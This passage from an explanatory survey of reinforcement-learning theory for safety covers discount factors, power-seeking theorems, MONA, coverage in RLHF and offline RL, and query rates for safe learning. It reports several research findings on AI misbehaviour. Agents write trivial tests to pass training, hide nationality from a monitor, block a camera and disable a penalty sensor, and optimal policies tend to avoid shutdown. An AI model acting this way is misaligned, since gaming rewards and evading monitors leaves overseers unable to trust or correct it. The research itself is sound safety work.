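In some environments the threshold is extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of them, and one simple case is a gamble that gives a reward of −1 per try and leads to a reward of 1 per step forever if the agent wins a given number of coin flips in a row. With 10 flips, the gamble is worth taking only if γ exceeds about 0.9990. With 20 flips, γ must exceed about 0.999999. This is a worst-case result, and the threshold is much lower in many environments. The requirement is also milder if designers only want the best long-run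 average reward and the environment has no randomness, since the necessary 1/(1 − γ) then grows at most in proportion to W · n³.

### Patience and cooperation

Patience also matters when agents deal with each other repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The usual payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does.

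Now suppose the game repeats without end, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets R/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is one half for the usual payoffs. At γ = 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

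The condition is necessary for both players to cooperate in every round of an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). A player can always secure at least P per round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than permanent defection, and if that threat fails, every other threat fails too. Milder punishments work only if the players are more patient. Under tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, deterring a player from alternating between defection and cooperation requires γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds.

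A high enough discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the other player will always defect, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later. At γ = 0.99, two permanent defectors each get a discounted total of 100, while two permanent cooperators each get 300, but neither defector can do better by changing strategy alone.

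An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) may illustrate this. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. They could both have earned more over the series by taking turns to win at a very low price. During training they found ways to signal their limits, such as opening at 0.0001 with a high limit and at 0.01 with a low one, and their rewards rose when they coordinated. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits. The researchers think the training setup probably caused this, so the result is only suggestive. Designers might also be glad that cooperation failed here, since the agents would have been colluding.

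### Far-sighted agents and power

A patient agent has more reason to acquire resources and keep its options open, including the option of not being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this argument. It defines the power of a state as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and rescaled to a per-step figure. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, while a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

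A small example shows how the discount factor enters. An agent can enter an "off" state and stay there forever, or it can spend one step in a corridor and then settle in the best of nine rooms. Every state, including the off state, has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The probability that staying on is optimal works out to

(1 − γ)/2 + γ · 9/10.

An agent that looks only at the next reward stays on half the time. This rises to 70 percent at γ = 0.5 and 86 percent at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 90 percent as γ approaches 1.

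Turner and colleagues' main theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, rather than assuming random rewards. If the agent can settle in several different states, at least as many reassignments favor ending up outside the off state as in it. In this sense, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They also have a result for every discount factor, but it requires the options that follow one action to include an exact copy of the options that follow the other. For agents with γ merely close to 1, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

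These results give a reason to train short-sighted agents, but they don't show that such agents are safe. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a tendency to seek power, so an agent that doesn't meet them may still seek power. If taking control of something brings reward on the next step, even the most short-sighted agent will do it. Also, "most" here means most reassignments, all weighted equally, while designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

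The theorems also assume that agents are perfectly optimal, and real agents are not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes this assumption by extending the argument to a wide range of decision procedures, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

### Training an agent one step at a time

The most developed proposal for short-sighted training is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward, as if γ were zero, plus an approval score, which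 is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval score, for example by misleading the overseer. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

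- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well in training and badly on held-out tests. MONA scored lower in training and higher on the held-out tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the wording, and a monitor missed it. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
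- **A camera and a hole.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes.

Basing the overseer's approval on what actually happens after an action brings back the incentive that short-sighted training removes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, even though it was still optimizing only one step.

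Heath (2026) followed up on the camera setting in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, comparing the original team's released data (the first two rows below) with new runs in which simple classifiers replaced the perfect overseer.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

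The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among methods for addressing deception by agents, but the experiments on MONA so far are small and artificial.

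Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that short-sightedness guarantees an agent won't hack its reward. An agent can still take the first step of a hack if that step also brings a high immediate reward. They give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so a longer horizon doesn't reliably bring a higher return. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. They write that MONA "may be necessary (but not sufficient)" for future systems, and they didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

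### Harm that arrives after the agent stops looking

Delayed penalties stop working when an agent is too short-sighted. By the formula in the last section, deterring an act that gains g with a penalty 10 steps later requires a penalty of 2.9g at γ = 0.9 and 1,024g at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, no finite penalty is enough.

Patience can also cause a problem if the agent can escape the penalty. Suppose an unsafe act earns a reward of 1 and brings a penalty of 10 after 10 steps, and the agent can give up 0.2 of reward to disable the sensor that triggers the penalty. At γ = 0.5 the discounted penalty is only about 0.01, so the agent commits the act openly. At γ = 0.9 it is about 3.5, so the agent disables the sensor first and keeps 0.8. This agent behaves safely only if disabling the sensor loses it more reward than the act earns. A far-sighted agent is therefore better when designers can protect the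 penalty from tampering, but it may be worse when they can't, because it hides the harm.

MONA avoids this choice by counting later harm in the approval score at the moment of the act. It therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. To deter an act that gains g, an overseer who always recognizes the danger must deduct more than g. One who recognizes it only a fifth of the time must deduct more than 5g each time, and one who never recognizes it can't deter the act at all. An ordinary far-sighted agent could still learn from the later penalty itself. The overseer's limits also restrict which good plans the agent can find. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and turned out to be brilliant.

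An intermediate horizon can help. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval scores in the camera setting, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task, but those that looked too far ahead blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without hacking. In the grid world, the researchers could find those horizons by trying every one and checking for the single hack they had built in. Designers of a real system would have to choose a horizon without knowing which hacks are possible or how many steps they take.

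## What the training data and the base model must already contain

A learning algorithm can reinforce only behavior that appears in the training data or in the agent's own attempts. An agent that faces the right penalties and looks far enough ahead can still fail to learn what its designers want if it never encounters an example. Coverage is the probability of the desired behavior under the training data or the model from which training starts.

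Developers of a language model start with a base model, a network trained to predict text, and train it further. If the base model gives the right response to some prompt with probability 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 samples on average to see that response once. A batch of 10,000 samples has a 37 percent chance of not containing it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 samples.

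A common measure of a base model's coverage is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target policy's probability to the base model's. A larger ratio means worse coverage. If the target policy always gives the right response and the base model gives it with probability 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000. If the base model can't produce the response at all, the ratio is infinite and no number of samples is enough. Language models give nearly every string some probability, so in practice the ratio is finite, but it may require far more samples than anyone could draw.

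### Learning from a fixed dataset

Coverage matters most when the agent can't try anything new. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from records of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records. If the doctors always chose treatment A, the records would be the same whether treatment B cured everyone or no one. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, by the two-environment argument from the slot machines.

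If the doctors chose B for 10 percent of patients, the ratio for a policy that always chooses B is 10, and about a hundred of every thousand records show patients who received B. The ratio grows quickly when decisions come in sequence. If a treatment plan requires B at five consecutive visits, and the doctors chose B independently 10 percent of the time at each, about 1 patient in 100,000 received the whole plan.

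The concentrability coefficient extends this ratio to every policy at once. For each state-action pair, the ratio is the highest probability with which any policy can reach that pair at any single step, divided by the pair's share of the records. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios, and it is infinite if the records leave out any pair that some policy could reach.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that good coverage in this sense is not enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data, even when combined with realizability, the standard assumption about the model. Realizability means that the algorithm has a list of candidate value functions (estimates of the return from each state and action) that includes the true one. The result confirmed a conjecture that Chen and Jiang made in 2019.

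The theorem shows that for any number of states S from 9 upward, there are environments in which an algorithm with fewer than c · S^(1/3) records, where c is a fixed constant, loses a constant fraction of the highest possible return. This holds even with only two actions, a concentrability coefficient of at most 16, and a list of just two candidates that includes the value function of every policy, not just the best one. An agent with 100 on-off sensors can have 2^100 states. Ignoring c, the bound is then about 10 billion records, and it doubles with every three additional sensors.

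The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The records include states that no policy can reach in the real environment, and these create spurious correlations with the states that matter. When there are finitely many states and actions, good coverage always makes the best policy identifiable, so an algorithm with enough records could find it despite these correlations. But when the number of states is huge, the algorithm never has enough records to do this.

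A second theorem covers records collected by running real policies, which can't visit unreachable states. The number of records must be at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the permitted concentrability coefficient and γ the discount factor. At C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, the second quantity is only 4, so the bound is weak. At C = 640, that quantity is about a million. Both theorems are worst-case results, and learning in a more structured environment may require far less data.

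To get a guarantee, theorists add a stronger assumption, usually completeness. It requires that if the algorithm takes any candidate on its list and updates it by looking one step ahead, the result is also on the list. With completeness and good coverage, standard methods need a number of records that doesn't depend on the number of states. But Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to the list can break completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) similarly notes that richer models can violate the assumption more severely than simple ones. A designer therefore can't rely on a larger network to satisfy it.

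### Preference training with and without fresh samples

Developers face a similar choice between old and new data when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then have the language model generate new responses and reinforce those that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model keeps the language model from drifting too far. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the fixed set of pairs, without a reward model or new responses.

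Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and online RLHF, which early papers treated as equivalent in theory, need different coverage. DPO needs global coverage, which is a limit on the probability ratio between every possible policy and the starting model. Online RLHF needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

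Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people prefer A to B three times out of four. DPO's training objective depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so with a suitable setting, a model that gives A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent satisfies it. A model that gives A 30 percent of the time, B 10 percent, and C 60 percent satisfies it equally well, even though nobody has ever rated C. Online RLHF rules out the second model because it measures KL divergence from the starting model on the responses of the model being trained, and the second model's divergence is infinite.

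Global coverage is very demanding. If any policy is allowed, the starting model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C, so C can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 responses of ten tokens. The local condition is milder, but Song and colleagues point out that a policy at a modest KL divergence from the starting model can still make some response exponentially more likely than the starting model does. They therefore have to assume that the local limit is reasonably small.

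They also tested a compromise that trains on the fixed pairs but uses fresh samples to control the KL divergence. This method beat DPO on a summarization task and on general chat benchmarks.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, later studied how coverage changes during training. They analyze a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the current model in every round. If each batch is larger than a threshold set by coverage, the updated model covers the target better than the last one did, which makes the next batch more informative. The total number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε grows as C · log(1/ε), where C is now a coverage threshold. Any method limited to pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case. For C = 100 and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the on-policy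 method needs about 460 pairs, and a method limited to the starting model needs a million.

The starting model's coverage still determines how much data the first round needs. The proof also assumes that preferences follow a simple formula and that the model adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, though, the on-policy version outperformed the fixed one and improved steadily from round to round.

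A KL penalty can also make a high score informative about coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that a policy close to the best score, with the penalty included, must cover the best policy to a certain degree. Their average coverage ratio is at most

1 + κ · (gap in score)/β.

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty and κ grows roughly as e^(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, β = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the ratio is at most 1.9. With β = 0.1, the limit rises to about 485 million, which is too large to be useful to a designer. Without a penalty there is no limit, because a policy that always picks the second-best response may score almost as well as the best policy without ever producing the best response.

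### Finding a hidden response

If coverage is poor, a cleverer algorithm might search more efficiently than one that draws samples until a good one appears. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) found that coverage sets a minimum computing time for any algorithm in their framework, but not a minimum amount of reward data.

The framework counts two kinds of request. A reward query asks a person or an automatic checker to score a response. A sampling query asks a model for a response to a given prompt. There are far too many responses for the algorithm to list, so it learns that a response exists only when a sampling query returns it. The algorithm may sample from any model in the class it is training in the generous version, but only from the base model in the strict version.

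The lower bound holds even in the generous version. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1 and Y possible responses, an algorithm that works on every problem in the class must either make at least Y/8 reward queries, which is hopeless when Y is astronomical, or make a number of sampling queries of at least the order of the smallest of

e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)) and C.

Here d is the number of features the model uses to describe a response, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and C is the largest coverage ratio the problems may have. The proof uses a problem with one good response, which the algorithm must find and the base model rarely gives. The algorithm can search the model's possible settings for one that makes this response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model about C times until the response appears.

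The second quantity appears because the KL penalty limits how far the target can move from the base model. No response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, or about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. A designer who wants a behavior that the base model produces once in a billion samples must weaken the penalty before better sampling can help.

Reward data behave differently. An earlier method called XPO needs a number of reward queries that depends on d and the permitted error but not on coverage. However, nobody had shown how to run it in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few reward queries and also has a running time that grows only polynomially with C. It works in two phases:

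- It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already kept. The number of pairs it keeps has a limit that depends on d and not on how many it draws.
- It fits a reward model to the results, uses this model to choose among further samples from the base model, requests rewards for a few of them, and repeats. It ignores the reward model's estimates for responses unlike any it has kept.

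If the coverage ratio C rises from 100 to 10,000, the guarantee allows about 100 times as many sampling queries and the same number of reward queries. This trade is useful when rewards come from expensive human experts and sampling takes little compute. But the final policy also works by sampling and selecting, so each response takes on the order of C samples from the base model.

The coverage bound holds only within this framework. A language model writes one token at a time, and an algorithm that can explore from partly written responses may need much less. If the target policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the probability ratio is 2^20, about a million, for the whole response but only 2 per token. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the per-token ratio, provided that a token-by-token model of the same simple form can represent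 the target policy. They describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

### Best-of-N sampling and coverage collapse

The simplest way to use a base model with good coverage is best-of-N sampling, which requires no training. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a reward function picks the highest-scoring one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage for this method by the expected number of samples before a best response appears, averaged over prompts. The chance that none of the N responses is a best one is at most this number divided by N.

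An average of this kind can obscure large differences between prompts. If the model succeeds half the time on each of nine prompts and once in 10,000 attempts on a tenth, it needs an average of about 1,000 samples per success, nearly all because of the tenth prompt.

Reinforcement learning can do worse than best-of-N from the same starting point. Best-of-N always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes. If training makes the best response rarer, it has fewer chances to reinforce that response. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the reward is rising, and they call it coverage collapse.

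The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic method on which most current ones build, which raises the probability of responses according to their rewards. For any permitted error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and a base model with a coverage cost of at most 6, for which the following holds. Run REINFORCE with a fixed learning rate a of at most 1/5 and a KL penalty of any strength toward the base model, or no penalty. If the policy eventually comes within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, then at some earlier step the coverage cost exceeded

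(1/7) · e^(1/(4√ε)),

and the total number of steps is at least

e^(1/(4√ε))/(630 · a · √ε).

The expected reward keeps rising until that earlier step. Without a KL penalty, the minimum number of steps is even larger, 2/(315a) · e^(1/(16ε)). The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

The problem in the proof has one best response with a reward of 1, a runner-up with a reward of 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε responses with a reward of 0. The base model gives the best response with probability 1/6, the runner-up with probability 1/3, and the rest with a total probability of 1/2.

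Suppose ε = 0.001, so that the runner-up earns 0.997. The average reward at the start is 0.499. REINFORCE changes each response's score by the product of the learning rate, the response's probability, and its reward minus the average. Without the learning rate, that product is 1/6 · 0.501, or 0.084, for the best response and 1/3 · 0.498, or 0.166, for the runner-up. The runner-up's score rises about twice as fast, despite its slightly lower reward, because the model gives it twice as often.

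Each worthless response is so rare that its score hardly moves. These responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's score keeps growing, and the best response soon loses probability for the same reason. By the time the average reward has climbed close to 0.997, the best response is only 0.003 better than average and the model almost never gives it, so its score hardly moves either.

With the largest permitted learning rate, the bounds come to:

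| Permitted error ε | Probability of the best response falls below | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no useful bound | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 390 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion | about 10^270 |

On the same problem, best-of-N needs only 14 samples to bring the expected reward within 0.0001 of the maximum, far fewer than training needs. However, it has to draw new samples for every prompt, whereas training is done once.

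The table also shows how narrow the result is. At an error of 1 percent, it has almost no content. A model that settles on the second-best response loses only 3ε, or 0.0003 in the last row, which most designers would accept. The loss matters more if the reward function barely separates a good response from a seriously flawed one. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse in realistic training too, because their example is so simple, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

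### Resetting the reference

A KL penalty toward the base model should in principle prevent the collapse, but it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. In the example, the policy can come within ε of the best reward only if the penalty's weight is at most about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak starts to pull the model back only after coverage has collapsed.

Huang and colleagues propose strongly penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model, which the developers regularly replace with the latest version of the model. Each stage between replacements allows only a small change, but the changes add up. If the algorithm solves every stage exactly, each stage multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the response's reward and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The best response gets the largest multiplier every time,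 so its probability never falls. After t stages, the shortfall in reward is at most log(C)/(ηt), where C is the base model's coverage coefficient.

In the example with η = 1, the best response starts with half the runner-up's probability, and that ratio grows by a factor of e^(3ε) per stage. The policy comes within 0.0001 of the best reward after about 4,600 exact stages.

Real training solves each stage only approximately, but Huang and colleagues prove that the method tolerates small errors. For most prompts (at least 82 percent in a run of 1,000 stages), every version of the model then gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For models trained by adjusting a linear layer on fixed features, they also show that the total number of gradient steps grows as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

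This is a large improvement for very small errors, but at ε = 0.0001 the formula gives 10^12 steps before constants, more than the 57 billion in the table. For ordinary accuracies, a simulation is better evidence. Huang and colleagues changed the example so that the second-best response earned 0.8 and the base model gave the best response 1 time in 16. REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. Training with a strong penalty took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10.

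The training procedures for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL already used resets, replacing the reference periodically, and the method behind the Kimi models did so implicitly. ProRL reset the reference because the penalty toward a fixed one could come to dominate the training objective and slow the updates. Other successful recipes use no KL penalty, so resets are one known repair but aren't necessary for good results. The theory also treats each response as a single action and doesn't cover agents that act over many rounds.

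### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If training depends this heavily on the base model, perhaps it only makes existing abilities more reliable. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k estimates how many of the problems a model can solve at all.

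Training can raise the first number and lower the second. Suppose a test has two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models were better at small k, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, did add new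 abilities.

A base model given many attempts may guess the right answer without valid reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, since it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. Other researchers who scored the reasoning as well as the final answer have reached more favorable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

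GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes, if every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens 99.8 percent of the time, so the problems from which the model has most to learn have the least effect on it.

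This evidence does not fully support the popular claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model already does. Yue and colleagues wrote about the methods of the time, and suggested that longer training and multi-turn interaction with an environment might do more. They also noted that random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a base model "already" has an ability therefore depends on how many samples one draws.

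ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu et al., 2025) is the main counterexample. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL's resets may help, since rare solutions that survive the early stages remain available later. But the theory of resets can't explain the expansion by itself, because it guarantees only that training makes full use of what the base model can already produce.

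A more likely explanation is that training on easier problems makes harder ones learnable. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and the base model gets each one right 1 time in 100. It solves the whole problem about 1 time in 10,000, which is too rare to learn from. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the hard problem 81 percent of the time, even though it has never seen a solution to it. Huang and colleagues review theoretical work that is consistent with this. In some models of multi-step reasoning, direct training needs exponentially many samples, while training in stages of increasing difficulty needs only polynomially many.

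Cai and colleagues tested staged training on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Plain reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, which agrees with the earlier findings. The staged method raised it by 9.8 points.

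The gain shows that a designer may need only a few dozen examples to make up for missing coverage. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the base model, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem raises the score on either by more than 3 points.

At each stage of training, the current model must succeed often enough to provide a usable training signal. This is a weaker condition than the popular claim that the base model must already be able to solve the final task. Designers can check the condition for the first stage before training by sampling from the base model a few hundred times and counting how often the behavior they want appears. If it never does, they can add demonstrations or easier tasks. Checking for unwanted behavior is also worthwhile, because a way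 of cheating that appears once in 10,000 samples will appear about 100 times in a training run of a million samples.

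## How often a learning agent must ask for help

The training methods in the last section rely on trial and error. A surgical robot can't learn that way if one bad attempt does irreparable harm. It needs another source of information, most obviously a mentor, a person or trusted program that can show it what to do. The query rate is the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help. Designers would like this rate to fall toward zero as the agent learns, but in some problems an agent whose rate falls this way is almost certain to cause a disaster.

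### When every step carries a risk

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. At each step of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

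Small risks compound quickly when the payoffs from each step are multiplied together. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on every step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. Here the total loss has to shrink, whereas most learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink, which allows any number of mistakes over a long enough run.

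The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from its queries. Plaut and colleagues make this easier by assuming local generalization, which means that what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If two inputs are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other changes the payoff by at most L · r, where L is a constant.

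### Why rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this help, an algorithm's worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer if its queries are a vanishing share of its steps. A regret of 1 means the mentor is always safe and the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe. The theorem holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

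The proof cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. The agent has two actions, and a coin toss for each section decides which one is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the section's edges and dips in a V shape toward the middle, as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other. In a section it has never queried, the agent cannot tell two possible environments apart, as in the slot-machine argument, and can only guess.

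Take a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. A mistake in the middle of a section carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the average mistake carries half that. An agent that guesses is wrong half the time, so its average risk is 1 in 80,000 per step. Its chance of getting through the run is

(1 − 1/80,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−12.5),

or about 4 in a million, while the mentor is always safe. A hundred queries hardly help, because they cover at most 1 percent of the sections.

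The number of sections has to suit the number of queries. If there are too few sections, the agent can query them all, and if there are too many, each mistake has too little effect to matter. With a million sections, an agent that guesses gets through the run 88 percent of the time. The proof uses roughly the square root of the product of queries and steps, which is 10,000 sections for 100 queries and a million steps.

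With 10,000 queries (1 percent of the steps), an agent that knew where the sections were could query each one on its first visit and never make a mistake, provided there were no more than 10,000 sections. On a problem with 20,000 sections, it would have to guess in half of them, and its chance of getting through would be roughly 4 percent. With 100,000 queries, its chance would be roughly three in four even on the worst problem of this kind. An agent that must handle every such problem therefore must keep asking for help on a substantial share of steps, however long it has been running. Asking this often is necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could waste all its queries on one section.

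### Mentors that an agent can learn to imitate

The construction relies on a mentor whose behavior can be arbitrarily complicated. With 10,000 sections there are 2^10,000 possible mentors. Plaut and colleagues show that the impossibility result no longer holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting with no risk of catastrophe.

The VC dimension of a class is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of right answers. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The class of mentors in the impossibility proof has a VC dimension equal to the number of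 sections, which grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the braking rules don't meet. The agent also needs local generalization or something like it. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and an agent that rarely asks can't avoid every mistake even when the VC dimension is finite.

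The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually proposes an action by drawing a policy at random according to the weights. It also queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is too far away, it treats the situation as unfamiliar and asks.

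The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be. For a million steps and one-dimensional inputs, the recommended settings are a random query on 10 percent of steps and a distance limit of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then makes about 100 mistakes. With L = 1, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total risk is at most about 1 percent.

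For inputs with n dimensions, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps, and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks for help therefore goes to zero, but very slowly. Over a million steps, it is about 10 percent at n = 1 and 72 percent at n = 10. If each answer takes the mentor 30 seconds, the mentor works about 830 hours at n = 1 and 6,000 hours at n = 10. The regret bound at n = 10 is still about 0.5, which is too high to offer much of a safety guarantee.

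Most practical agents have far more than ten numbers in their input, but the relevant count is the number of dimensions in some representation that places similar situations close together. This may be much smaller than the number of pixels in a camera image. The query figures are sufficient for this algorithm, but another method might need fewer questions.

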